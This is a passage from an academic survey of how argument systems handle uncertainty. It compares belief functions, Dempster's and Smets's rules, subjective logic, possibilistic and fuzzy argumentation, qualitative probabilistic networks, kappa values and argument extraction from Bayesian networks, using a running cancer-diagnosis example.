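Haenni, Kohlas and Lehmann developed this approach into probabilistic argumentation systems in 2000. As Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, in *Possible Semantics for a Common Framework of Probabilistic Logics*, describe them, such a system consists of logical premises and a probability distribution over some of the variables in them. The distribution can come from a Bayesian network, so the assumptions no longer have to be independent. If none of the variables has a probability, a claim has support 1 if the premises prove it and 0 if they do not. If all of them have probabilities, the degree of support is an ordinary conditional probability. Logic and probability theory are therefore the two extreme cases. (Haenni and colleagues call plausibility the "degree of possibility", but it does not follow the maximum rule of possibility theory.)

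These systems reason entirely in classical logic, as *Embedding Default Logic in Propositional Argumentation Systems* points out. They can still represent undercutting, because new facts can reduce the support for a claim by ruling out assumptions. For example, suppose the patient was dieting and a rule states that the argument from weight loss fails for dieters. Only the arguments with labels 0.5 and 0.4 remain, and support for cancer falls from 0.77 to 0.375, with 0.25 against and 0.375 uncommitted.

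Haenni and colleagues also show that a label of 0.7 is ambiguous even when it means reliability. When unreliable, an incompetent source gives no information, as in the table above, whereas a dishonest source states the opposite of the truth. If the patient's three arguments came from dishonest sources, only two configurations would be consistent. In one, both arguments for cancer are right and the blood test is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21. In the other, both arguments for cancer are wrong and the blood test is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. Support for cancer is 0.21/0.27 = 0.78, almost the same as before, but for a different reason. The argument from old age now makes no difference, because its source is right half the time. The blood test is now evidence for cancer, because it is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

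### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published an example that discussions of Dempster's rule have cited ever since. Two doctors diagnose the same patient. The first assigns mass 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule discards 0.9999 of the combined mass and gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

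The same problem arises in probability theory. All the masses here are on single diagnoses, so multiplying the corresponding likelihoods by Bayes' rule would also leave only the tumour. This conclusion is correct if the first doctor has truly excluded concussion and the second has truly excluded meningitis. But it is hard to believe that both are infallible about what they exclude when they disagree so strongly.

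Shafer's standard example for belief functions is a witness of uncertain reliability, and his theory allows for such uncertainty by discounting, which moves part of a source's mass to the set of all possibilities. If each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of being wholly unreliable, belief in the tumour drops from 1 to about 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each. Haenni likewise blamed the model, not the rule, in a 2005 reply to Zadeh. In the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which reworks the model, meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumour has 0.019.

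Philippe Smets instead dropped the division by 1 − k, which leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set. That mass may indicate that the true diagnosis is missing from the list. Zadeh's doctors would produce a conflict of 0.9999, a clear sign that something is wrong with the inputs. For the patient, the result would be 0.51 for cancer, 0.06 against, 0.09 uncommitted and 0.34 in conflict. Smets's rule keeps information that Dempster's rule discards, but a doctor must still remove the conflict before choosing a treatment.

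### Provable or true?

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, agreed that belief functions are "probabilities of provability" but questioned why anyone would want them. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty. Relying instead on the probability that it must be faulty, because there is no other explanation, could lead to poor decisions about which parts to replace.

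The original burglar alarm example does not include how often burglaries happen. Suppose they happen on one night in 10,000. Adding this as another assumption reduces the support for a burglary from 0.99 to about 0.01, because other causes of an alarm are a hundred times as common as burglaries. Even if burglaries happened on one night in a hundred, the support would be only about a half.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer replied that the probability Pearl wanted "sometimes simply does not exist". Shafer accepted that Pearl might be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but doubted that Pearl could learn much from it about his own home on a particular sunny afternoon. The reply is reasonable when no relevant frequency is available, but it does not justify ignoring a rough frequency that is plainly relevant, such as how rare a disease is.

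Pearl also found that the two parts of the calculation seldom suit the same problem. A manager planning a construction project may ask about necessity, such as the probability that shortages will force a change of design. But the manager cannot discard contradictions, because a contradiction here means that the project cannot meet its schedule, which could really happen. In diagnosis, discarding contradictions makes sense because the patient is in some definite state, but the doctor wants to know what is true rather than what is necessary. Pearl concluded that belief functions are useful for pooling evidence only if the result then updates an ordinary probability or a set of firm beliefs. In the patient's case, this would mean combining the arguments about her with a starting probability, which gave 17 per cent.

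In his best-known counterexample, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the sandwich is, but until he knows which it is, neither heads nor tails would prove that he wins, so his belief in winning is 0. That belief rises to 0.5 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for information that makes no difference to the odds.

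Shafer answered that changing one's beliefs in response to new information is strictly justified only under a protocol, a specification of what one could learn and when. He added that sets of probability distributions can violate Pearl's principle too. But he admitted that when there is a protocol and a belief will rise whatever one learns, it seems odd that the belief has not risen already. In the sandwich story, Paul knows exactly what he might learn and the coin gives him a definite probability of winning, so neither of Shafer's replies resolves this example.

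The same difficulty affects ordinary if-then rules. In one of Pearl's medical examples, a patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, and each can cause the same complication. Suppose the rule from hepatitis to the complication has strength 0.9 and the rule from cirrhosis 0.7. Since nobody knows which disease the patient has, the complication is provable only if both rules hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Yet any probabilities for the two diseases that sum to 1 would put the probability of the complication between 0.7 and 0.9. Dividing one disease into subtypes, each with its own rule, would lower the support further. A degree of support can therefore be well below every probability compatible with the rules.

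Shafer also objected to the word "provability" because he thought it suggested permanent logical rules. A witness may have been reliable on 70 per cent of past occasions, but the link between her reliability and a woman having left the building holds only on this occasion. Pearl kept his interpretation. In a 1999 message, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, he called it "probability of necessity" and wrote that it had settled all his difficulties with the theory.

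### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the theory of belief functions, records an opinion as belief in the claim (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), three numbers that sum to 1. Under Dempster's rule, the opinion about the patient's cancer is (0.77, 0.09, 0.14). Jøsang's full version has a fourth number that serves as a prior probability. *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence* (Oren, Norman and Preece, 2007) leaves it out for simplicity.

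Their framework is for software agents that disagree about the state of their surroundings and can consult fallible sensors, possibly at a cost. The agents take turns putting forward arguments or using a sensor. Each argument follows a scheme with its own function for calculating an opinion about the conclusion. In their modus ponens example, the conclusion gets the same opinion as the weaker premise, but if belief in either premise is below 0.5, the conclusion gets (0, 0, 1), which means complete uncertainty.

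Discounting adjusts a secondhand opinion for the reliability of its source. Suppose a doctor's opinion of a relative's reliability is (0.6, 0, 0.4), and the relative's opinion that the patient has a symptom is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The doctor multiplies the relative's belief and disbelief by 0.6 and assigns the rest to uncertainty, giving (0.48, 0.06, 0.46). Distrust of a source never turns into disbelief in what the source reports, so the rule treats bad sources as incompetent rather than dishonest.

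To combine independent opinions about the same claim, Oren and colleagues use Jøsang's consensus operator by default:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/κ, d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/κ and u = u₁u₂/κ, where κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

The patient's three arguments are the opinions (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), which combine to (0.67, 0.13, 0.20). This result is more cautious than that of Dempster's rule. The whole difference comes from the two arguments for cancer, because the two methods agree exactly on how to combine a purely favourable opinion with a purely unfavourable one. The operator adds the ratios b/u, as if each opinion were a batch of observations. The arguments for cancer have ratios of 2.33 and 1, which add up to 3.33 and give a belief of 0.77 from these two arguments alone. Dempster's rule gives 0.85 for the same two because either argument would prove cancer on its own if it held.

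Oren and colleagues let arguments on either side shift the combined opinion, rather than representing rebutting and undercutting as attacks. A condition in a scheme can still prevent an argument from applying. They concede that the consensus operator fails in some cases. It is also undefined when two opinions both have zero uncertainty, a case they avoid by assuming that sensors reflect reality.

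### Higher-order uncertainty

Belief and plausibility may themselves be uncertain if the probabilities of the assumptions are not known exactly. In *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, Straßer and Michajlova (2023) extend Haenni's system to this case by allowing a set of probability distributions. They define the degree of support as the lowest value over the set and the degree of possibility as the highest.

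Straßer and Michajlova's first example needs only one distribution. A conference will allow online participation if there is a wave of COVID, which has a probability of 0.7, and nobody knows what the organizers will do if there is no wave. The claim that the conference will allow online participation has support 0.7 and possibility 1. A second conference will allow online participation only if there is a wave, so support and possibility are both 0.7. They consider the argument about the first conference stronger, because its conclusion could also be true without a wave.

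They propose several ways to turn the two values into one strength. The simplest is the midpoint, which would be 0.84 for the patient's cancer. Other measures give more weight to the degree of support, or reduce the strength when the two values are far apart.

To compare these measures with human judgement, they asked 42 students in philosophy seminars to rate arguments on a scale from very weak to very strong. The questions were about drawing balls from an urn or about medical investigations. Averaged over all the questions, the ratings were close to the midpoint of support and possibility, but the match was worse for particular kinds of argument. Arguments with support 1/3 and possibility 1 had an average rating of 0.58, below the midpoint of 0.67. Those with support 0 and possibility 1/3 averaged 0.29, well above the midpoint of 0.17.

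Context also affected the ratings. An argument with a precisely known probability had an average rating of 0.45 when it was about an urn, while one of the same logical form about medicine averaged 0.32. Context made almost no difference when the probabilities were imprecise, and Straßer and Michajlova could not explain why. The students marked their ratings on a scale without numbers, so converting the marks to values between 0 and 1 may account for some of the mismatch with the formulas.

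## Possibility theory and fuzzy sets in argument systems, 1993 to 2016

Belief functions give the two arguments that the patient has cancer more weight together than either has alone. How much more depends on whether the arguments fail independently, which a doctor may be unable to know. Possibility theory does not require this knowledge, because it gives a claim the strength of its strongest argument and ignores the others. Possibility theory and fuzzy logic both use minimum and maximum, but fuzzy logic uses them to combine degrees of truth. Several argument systems have borrowed from both theories, and some do not make clear whether their numbers measure truth or belief.

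### The weakest link and the best argument

Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, a paper first presented in 1993, start with a database in which every fact and rule has a degree of certainty, meaning a lower bound on its necessity. An argument for a claim is a consistent set of these statements that proves the claim and contains nothing superfluous. It is as strong as its least certain statement. This weakest-link rule follows from the definition of necessity. "A and B" is false if either part is false, and the possibility that at least one is false is the higher of the two possibilities, so

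N(A and B) = 1 − max(1 − N(A), 1 − N(B)) = min(N(A), N(B)).

Each argument for a claim sets a minimum for the claim's necessity. If one argument requires at least 0.7 and another at least 0.5, a necessity of 0.7 satisfies both. Benferhat and colleagues accept a claim if its best argument is stronger than every argument against it.

Suppose the facts about the patient are certain and the labels belong to the medical rules. The best argument for cancer has strength 0.7 and the only argument against it has strength 0.4, so the program accepts the diagnosis of cancer with certainty 0.7. The argument from old age does not raise that certainty.

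The database's inconsistency level measures how serious its worst contradiction is. The blood test limits the possibility of cancer to 0.6, and the arguments for cancer limit the possibility of its absence to 0.3. Consistency requires at least one of these to be 1. The higher is 0.6, so the inconsistency level is 0.4. Standard possibilistic logic accepts only conclusions supported above this level, which includes cancer at 0.7.

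Since only the order of the labels matters, experts who cannot supply reliable numbers could use "strong", "moderate" and "weak" instead. But twenty arguments of strength 0.5 cannot outweigh one objection of strength 0.6.

### When agreement should count

The weakest-link rule doesn't strengthen a claim when several arguments agree on it, which is an advantage when the arguments depend on each other. In the earlier example, two rules of strength 0.8 relied on one telephone report with reliability 0.6, and the correct probability was 0.576. The weakest-link rule gives each argument a strength of 0.6, and the claim has the same strength however many arguments rely on the report. The program doesn't need to compare the arguments' grounds or detect that they share a report.

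The same rule discards information when findings are independent. Three independent tests that each support a cancer diagnosis with strength 0.7 leave the diagnosis at 0.7, although most doctors would be more confident after the third test than after the first. Budán, Simari and colleagues (2019), in *An Approach to Characterize Graded Entailment of Arguments through a Label-based Framework*, let several arguments for one conclusion add to its strength. In their example, a man choosing between two houses hears from an estate agent that the area around one is safe, and from neighbours that the police there have been reinforced. The neighbours' report should count for more if they know this first-hand than if they heard it from the agent.

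The weakest-link rule is much less cautious about long arguments. It gives 0.9 to a chain of ten steps that each have probability 0.9, which is the highest possible probability that all ten hold. If no two steps ever fail together, the probability that all ten hold is 0.

### Keeping a conflict local

Standard possibilistic logic has the drowning problem, which means it discards every statement at or below the inconsistency level, even those unrelated to the contradiction. Suppose it is certain that an animal is a penguin, fairly certain that penguins are birds that do not fly, and less certain that birds fly and that birds have wings. The contradiction about flying makes the logic discard both of the least certain statements, so it can't conclude that the penguin has wings. In the patient's case, the dispute about cancer would eliminate an argument of strength 0.3 that she has arthritis.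 The method of Benferhat and colleagues keeps both conclusions because there are no arguments against them.

However, a program that uses this method may accept two claims without accepting them together. Suppose one scan of a patient shows a tumour and an equally reliable scan shows none. Patients with a tumour need an oncologist, and patients without one need a dietitian. The program accepts that she needs an oncologist and that she needs a dietitian, but not that she needs both, because no consistent argument proves both. Benferhat and colleagues therefore want the program to present its argument with every answer.

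They also propose recording the best argument on each side, which for cancer gives the pair (0.7, 0.4). If a rule with no argument against it leads from cancer to a further conclusion, the new pair is

for = min(premise, max(rule, objection)) and against = objection,

where "premise" is 0.7 and "objection" is 0.4. A rule of certainty 0.9 that cancer patients need an oncologist gives (0.7, 0.4). A rule of certainty 0.3 that cancer causes anaemia gives (0.4, 0.4), which favours neither side. The 0.4 against anaemia is only the inherited doubt about cancer, since the database has no argument against anaemia itself.

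### Possibilistic logic programming

Chesñevar, Simari and colleagues (2012), in *A Logic Programming Framework for Possibilistic Argumentation with Vague Knowledge*, first presented in 2004, built these ideas into a programming language called P-DeLP. Their example is a program that monitors an engine. It knows that three switches are on and that the engine is hot, and it argues as follows that the engine works:

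| Conclusion | Rule and its certainty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel is being pumped | Switch 1 is on (0.6) | min(1, 0.6) = 0.6 |
| The fuel is fine | Fuel is being pumped (0.3) | min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| Oil is being pumped | Switch 2 is on (0.8) | min(1, 0.8) = 0.8 |
| The oil is fine | Oil is being pumped (0.8) | min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8 |
| The engine works | The fuel and the oil are fine (0.3) | min(0.3, 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 |

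An opposing argument can attack any line of the table, and it succeeds if it is at least as strong as that line. For example, fuel pumped at low engine speed suggests a clogged pump, which gives an argument of strength 0.6 that the fuel is not fine. This argument defeats the second line, which has strength 0.3. But the attack depends on the claim that the speed is low, which has strength 0.8, and another rule gives an equally strong argument that the speed is not low, which is enough to block the attack.

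The program explores such exchanges as a tree. An argument stands if other arguments defeat all its attackers. Neither side may contradict itself or repeat an argument, and only a stronger argument can counter an attacker that was equal in strength to its target. Here the heat provides an argument of strength 0.95 that the engine does not work. Nothing defeats this argument, so the program returns "no" with necessity 0.95.

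In the patient's case, the blood test is too weak to defeat either argument for cancer, so the answer is "yes" with necessity 0.7. The logic of argumentation could not choose between the two sides when the labels were only plus and minus signs. P-DeLP can, but the losing argument has no effect on the final number, so cancer gets 0.7 whether the objection has strength 0.4 or 0.69. An objection of strength 0.7 changes the answer to "undecided", and one of 0.71 changes it to "no" with necessity 0.71, although few experts could defend a difference of 0.02 between labels.

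P-DeLP also allows vague statements such as "the engine speed is low", where "low" is a fuzzy set of speeds between 0 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The certainty that the speed is low is separate from the degree to which a particular speed counts as low.

### Why belief needs more than the parts

Suppose we know the patient's exact age and weight, and that she is elderly to degree 0.7 and thin to degree 0.4. Fuzzy logic makes "elderly and thin" true to degree 0.4, the lower of the two. One could argue for a function other than the minimum, but we can choose one and apply it to every pair of vague words.

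No such function exists for probability because, as Horvitz and colleagues objected, the answer also depends on how the two claims are related. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, "the first coin lands heads" has probability 0.5, as does each claim in this table.

| Second claim | Probability that both claims are true |
|---|---|
| The first coin does not land tails | 0.5 |
| The second coin lands heads | 0.25 |
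| The first coin lands tails | 0 |

The two probabilities determine only a range:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The necessity of an "and" claim can be calculated from the necessities of its parts, but the necessity of an "or" claim cannot. If nothing is known about the patient, "cancer" and "no cancer" both have necessity 0, but "cancer or no cancer" has necessity 1. Dubois and Prade proved more generally that a measure can take only the values 0 and 1 if it obeys all the laws of classical logic and its value for every compound claim is a continuous function of the values of the parts.

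### Elkan's argument against fuzzy logic

Elkan (1993), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, turned a similar result against fuzzy logic itself. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) published a new version under the same title, together with replies from other researchers. The argument makes four assumptions: "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, "not A" has one minus the degree of A, and logically equivalent sentences have equal degrees. In classical logic, "if she is elderly, she is thin" can be written in two equivalent ways:

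- It is not the case that she is elderly and not thin.
- She is thin, or she is neither elderly nor thin.

On the scale used earlier, a 64-year-old is elderly to degree 0.2. Suppose she is thin to degree 0.4. The first sentence then has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, and the second has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. Elkan proved that such mismatches disappear only if any two sentences have either the same degree or degrees that sum to 1, which allows at most two different degrees of truth.

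Dubois and Prade replied that the assumption about equivalent sentences is too strong. Fuzzy logic already departs from classical logic, because "she is elderly or she is not" is true only to degree 0.7 for a 74-year-old. It can also treat the two sentences above as different. Elkan had acknowledged that fuzzy logic keeps its intermediate values if it accepts only the equivalences that its own operations produce, but he thought these equivalences allow only limited reasoning.

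The reply works for vague words, but it does not help someone who uses fuzzy logic to measure belief in a precise claim. Whether a patient has cancer does not depend on how we word the question, so a doctor should have equal belief in two equivalent wordings. Fixed functions for "and", "or" and "not" cannot guarantee this.

Elkan also had practical objections. In one example, there is evidence of strength 0.5 that a melon is red inside and of strength 0.8 that it is green outside, and a watermelon is defined as a melon that is both. Taking the minimum gives 0.5 for watermelon, but he thought the answer should be higher because the findings reinforce each other. Whether he is right depends on what 0.5 means. If it is the probability that the melon is red inside given everything known, the probability that it is a watermelon cannot exceed 0.5. If it is the strength of one piece of evidence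 considered alone, the green rind may well make a red interior more likely.

Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Companies do not always publish what they use, so this is only moderate evidence that no such systems existed. Fuzzy logic had been very successful in control devices, such as a camcorder's image stabilizer, which Elkan attributed to their simplicity. These devices typically had fewer than 100 rules, did not chain them together, and used numbers that engineers or learning algorithms could tune. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, considers the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but adds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to show why it is a good model of vagueness and uncertainty.

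### Fuzzy attack graphs

In an ordinary attack graph, one argument either attacks another or does not. In 2008, Janssen, De Cock and Vermeir introduced attacks of different strengths. According to *Some properties of Janssen's fuzzy argumentation frameworks*, most fuzzy systems decide which arguments to accept by comparing a calculated number with a threshold, but a suitable threshold is hard to find. Janssen and his colleagues instead let an argument belong to the accepted set to a degree.

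da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2011), in *Changing One's Mind*, put the degrees on the arguments. Each argument starts with the degree of trust in its source, and its final label is

label(A) = min(trust in A, 1 − the highest label of any attacker of A).

In one example, a judge must decide whether John killed Mary. The judge fully trusts two witnesses but not the coroner, who is usually drunk. Each argument in the table attacks the one below it.

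| Argument | Trust | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner: Mary died before the show began | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second witness: John was at the theatre with me when she died | 1 | 0.7 |
| First witness: I saw John kill Mary | 1 | 0.3 |
| Judge: if John did not kill Mary, he is innocent | 1 | 0.7 |

If the judge then learns that the first witness has a grudge against John and lowers the trust in him to 0.2, the label for John's innocence rises to 0.8. We can check this figure by treating trust as the probability that an argument holds. The argument for innocence fails only if the coroner and the first witness are both right. If their errors are independent, it holds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. If their errors may be dependent in any way, the lowest possible probability is 0.8, the same as the label.

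The patient's case is harder because the arguments for and against cancer attack each other. Several pairs of labels satisfy the formula, from 0.7 for weight loss and 0.3 for the blood test to 0.6 and 0.4. The algorithm of da Costa Pereira and colleagues starts from the trust values and repeatedly moves each label halfway towards the value the formula requires, stopping at 0.65 and 0.35. The argument from age keeps its label of 0.5 and doesn't affect the others. A second formula converts the labels into beliefs by subtracting the best opposing label from the best supporting one, so belief in cancer is 0.3. P-DeLP gave 0.7 for the same arguments, and both figures are degrees of necessity. The blood test doesn't affect the P-DeLP figure, but in da Costa Pereira and colleagues' method it lowers the label for weight loss and is then subtracted from it.

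Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Gödel Fuzzy Argumentation Frameworks*, attach degrees to both arguments and attacks. In their example, "the tomatoes are stored well" has degree 0.7 and attacks "the tomatoes are rotten", which has degree 0.8. The attack has degree 0.9, because good storage prevents rot in most cases. The attack lowers the second degree to

min(0.8, 1 − min(0.7, 0.9)) = 0.3.

It is unclear what this 0.3 measures. Wu and colleagues use "degree of belief" and "degree of fuzziness" interchangeably, and they also say a degree of 0.8 means that most of the tomatoes are rotten. If 0.8 measures how rotten the tomatoes are, learning that they were stored well does not make them less rotten. If it measures belief, good storage is a reason to lower it, but the new value should depend on how often tomatoes rot with and without good storage.

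The numbers make most sense as proportions. Suppose that 70 per cent of the tomatoes are stored well and that 90 per cent of those do not rot. Then 7 per cent of all the tomatoes rot despite good storage, and at most another 30 per cent rot without it, so the limit is 0.37. Multiplying the first two degrees instead of taking their minimum gives the same limit, 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Wang and Wu (2020), in *The SCC-recursiveness Principle in Fuzzy Argumentation Frameworks*, kept the minimum when they developed a method for solving large graphs in parts. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026) offers both operations and a third, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which would put the limit for the tomatoes at 0.4.

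## Arguments translated into Bayesian terms, 1990 to 2023

Designers of argument systems have often chosen a formula for combining labels before deciding what the labels measure. Other researchers started from probability theory and asked what a label would have to mean for its formula to be correct. Their definitions are exact, but most of them give no verdict from the patient's three labels, because the labels leave out information needed to calculate one using probability theory.

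### Signs defined by inequalities

Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, a paper from the 1980s, kept the arrows of a Bayesian network but replaced its probabilities with signs. He developed the idea further in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). An arrow from A to B gets a plus sign if

P(B | A, x) ≥ P(B | ¬A, x) for every x,

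where x is any combination of the other direct causes of B. A minus sign reverses the inequality, 0 means that A makes no difference, and a question mark means that the direction is unknown. Two signs combine in one way if they follow each other in a chain and in another if they belong to separate paths between the same two claims.

| Signs | In a chain | On separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
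| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| 0 and + | 0 | + |
| 0 and − | 0 | − |
| 0 and ? | 0 | ? |
| ? and +, − or ? | ? | ? |

The rule for chains follows from the laws of probability. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) − P(C | ¬A) = [P(C | B) − P(C | ¬B)] × [P(B | A) − P(B | ¬A)],

so the sign of the whole is the product of the signs of the steps. Effects on separate paths add up instead, and the sum of a positive and a negative number can have either sign.

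For the patient, old age makes cancer more likely, while cancer makes weight loss more likely and a normal blood test less likely. The signs hold in reverse, so weight loss counts for cancer and the normal test counts against it. The plus signs from age and weight loss combine to a plus, but adding the minus from the blood test gives a question mark, which twenty more arguments for cancer would not change. The question mark also spreads to anything that depends on cancer, such as whether she needs an oncologist. The question mark is unhelpful but correct, because the signs are the same whether or not the blood test outweighs the other findings.

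The signs of the influences, positive or negative, are sometimes enough to decide between plans. Wellman considers a disease with a treatment that can have side effects and a test that carries some risk. The signs alone rule out five of the eight formally possible plans, including testing the patient and then treating her whatever the result. Numbers are needed to choose among the other three, which are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive.

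Qualitative networks can also represent undercutting. Renooij, Parsons and Pardieck (2003) explain in *Using Kappas as Indicators of Strength in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* that a network can store an additional sign for the influence that two causes have on each other once someone observes their common effect. With the probabilities used earlier, that sign is negative for cancer and dieting, so dieting again weakens the argument from weight loss.

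### Arguments about changes in probability

Parsons took his strict definition of the plus sign from Wellman and built it into the logic of argumentation. In his system, the label on a fact shows whether its probability rises, falls, stays the same, becomes 1 or becomes 0. The label on a rule indicates how a change in one claim affects another. His proofs, described earlier, show that the system is sound, and that it is complete when it reasons from causes to effects.

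Parsons added a double plus, which requires P(C | A, x) = 1 for every x, and a double minus, which requires the same probability to be 0. These labels can settle a conflict between arguments. In his example, an employee's illness makes dismissal more likely and his good research makes it less likely, so the overall effect is unknown. If he turns out to have embezzled money, the probability of dismissal becomes 1 whatever the other arguments are. Similarly, a biopsy that proved cancer would raise the patient's probability of cancer to 1 regardless of the other evidence.

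The translation also shows which rules of the original logic are unsafe. The logic of argumentation lets a program turn an argument for "A and B" into an argument for A. But a finding can make "cancer and anaemia" more probable while making cancer less probable, for example if it is a strong sign of anaemia and a weak sign against cancer. Parsons's version of the rule therefore returns "unknown" unless "A and B" has become certain.

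Some argument systems settle conflicts by preferring the argument with fewer steps. Parsons shows that this is correct only if the product of the effects along the shorter chain is at least as large as the product along the longer one. Longer chains tend to be weaker because each effect is at most 1, but three steps with an effect of 0.9 each have a product of 0.73, while two steps of 0.1 each have a product of 0.01.

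### Orders of magnitude

Kappa values lie between bare signs and full probabilities. They record roughly how many powers of a small number ε a probability contains:

κ(A) = n if εⁿ⁺¹ < P(A) ≤ εⁿ.

If ε is 0.1, probabilities above 0.1 have kappa value 0, those above 0.01 and up to 0.1 have value 1, and so on. Higher values mean greater surprise. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding kappa values, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest value.

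In the general practice described earlier, cancer has a probability of 0.05, so it starts with value 1 and its absence with value 0. Weight loss has a probability of 0.4 given cancer (value 0) and 0.05 given no cancer (value 1), so "cancer and weight loss" has value 1 + 0 and "no cancer and weight loss" has value 0 + 1. The two values are equal, so the doctor moves from disbelieving that the patient has cancer to having no firm belief either way. This is a reasonable summary of the exact probability of cancer given weight loss, which is 0.30.

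The method is too coarse for the patient's labels. The numbers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 all have kappa value 0, and so do the figures for the opposite claims, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. As a result, none of her arguments supports a belief in either direction.

Tamma and Parsons, in *Argumentation and qualitative probabilistic reasoning using the kappa calculus*, label each argument with a pair of values, one for the claim and one for its negation. Their rules run both from causes to effects and from effects to causes, and they present proofs that the system is sound and complete. But they combine arguments by taking the lowest value for the claim and the highest for its negation, which goes wrong when arguments conflict. Suppose one argument gives cancer 0 and no cancer 1, and another gives the reverse. The combined pair is 0 for cancer and 1 for no cancer, so the system concludes that the patient has cancer.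 If someone asks about "no cancer" instead, the same calculation leads to the opposite conclusion. The soundness proof considers causes that can each produce the effect on their own, so it does not cover an argument against the claim.

Renooij and colleagues instead used kappa values to measure the strength of each influence in a qualitative network. In their invented medical example, antibiotics reduce the risk of diarrhoea by curing typhoid but increase it by disturbing the gut bacteria. Signs alone give the overall effect as a question mark, meaning unknown. With the strengths they assume, and ε at 0.1, antibiotics reduce the risk by more than 0.00001 through typhoid and increase it by at most 0.000001 through the bacteria, so they reduce the risk overall. The method resolves such conflicts only when one influence is far stronger than the other. In the general practice example, the influences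 are too similar in strength, because cancer raises the chance of weight loss by 0.35 and lowers the chance of a normal blood test by 0.3, which are the same order of magnitude.

### Extracting arguments from a network

A court or hospital may have a Bayesian network with all its probabilities but find its results hard to understand. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) shows how to turn such a network into arguments, using a criminal case as a small example.

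| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The suspect has a motive | 0.05 |
| A psychologist reports a motive | 0.6 if he has one, 0.1 if not |
| The suspect committed the crime | 0.5 with a motive, 0.01 without |
| The suspect has an identical twin | 0.01 |
| The DNA matches | 1 if he committed the crime or has a twin, otherwise one in a million |

The method begins with the claim that the suspect committed the crime and works outwards to everything that could bear on it. The motive, the DNA match and the twin bear on it directly, and the psychologist's report bears on the motive. The graph does not depend on the evidence, so the program can reuse it when more evidence arrives. The program then removes every branch without evidence and, at each remaining step, keeps the conclusion that the evidence supports better.

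If the psychologist reports a motive and the DNA matches, the program constructs an argument in which the report supports the claim that the suspect has a motive, and the motive and the match support the claim that he committed the crime. The table gives an initial probability of 3.45 per cent that he did it. The report multiplies the odds by 4.1 and the match multiplies them by 100, which raises the probability to 94 per cent.

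Now suppose the police discover an identical twin. The match would have occurred whether or not the suspect committed the crime, so it no longer counts, and the probability of guilt falls to 13 per cent. Timmer and colleagues allow two measures of an argument's strength, which here give opposite conclusions. The evidence still favours guilt by the likelihood ratio, because it has multiplied the odds of guilt by 4.1, but the final odds favour innocence. A judge who saw only the winning argument would need to know which measure was used to select it. The same confusion between belief and change in belief had affected MYCIN.

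Timmer and colleagues also applied the method to a network based on a real lawsuit. After a car skidded and crashed, the passenger blamed the driver for speeding, and the driver said the drunk passenger had pulled the handbrake. The evidence favours "not speeding" by a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, but the odds against speeding are about 280,000 to 1 because the network starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the driver was speeding. Almost all the confidence in the conclusion comes from that starting probability, which the likelihood ratios do not include.

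Extracting arguments from a Bayesian network preserves the sizes of effects, which are lost when signs replace probabilities, but it does not keep separate arguments for and against a claim. Each extracted argument contains all the relevant evidence, and its conclusion holds "because or despite" that evidence. An opposing argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and the network's probabilities already determine which one wins. The method handles only claims with two possible values, and it explains a network's calculations without replacing them.

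Evidence cannot always be split into separate arguments. The DNA match alone multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, and the existence of a twin alone does not change them, but the two together also leave the odds unchanged. A list with one score for each finding would therefore be badly misleading. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) proposes a test for when a complex argument can be broken into simpler ones. A related article, *A framework to explain Bayesian models*, criticizes earlier extraction methods, including that of Timmer and colleagues, for studying the interactions between arguments only superficially. Timmer and colleagues do account for the interaction, since they calculate the strength of all the evidence together, but a reader cannot see from the total that the twin has cancelled the match.

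### How convincing an argument should be

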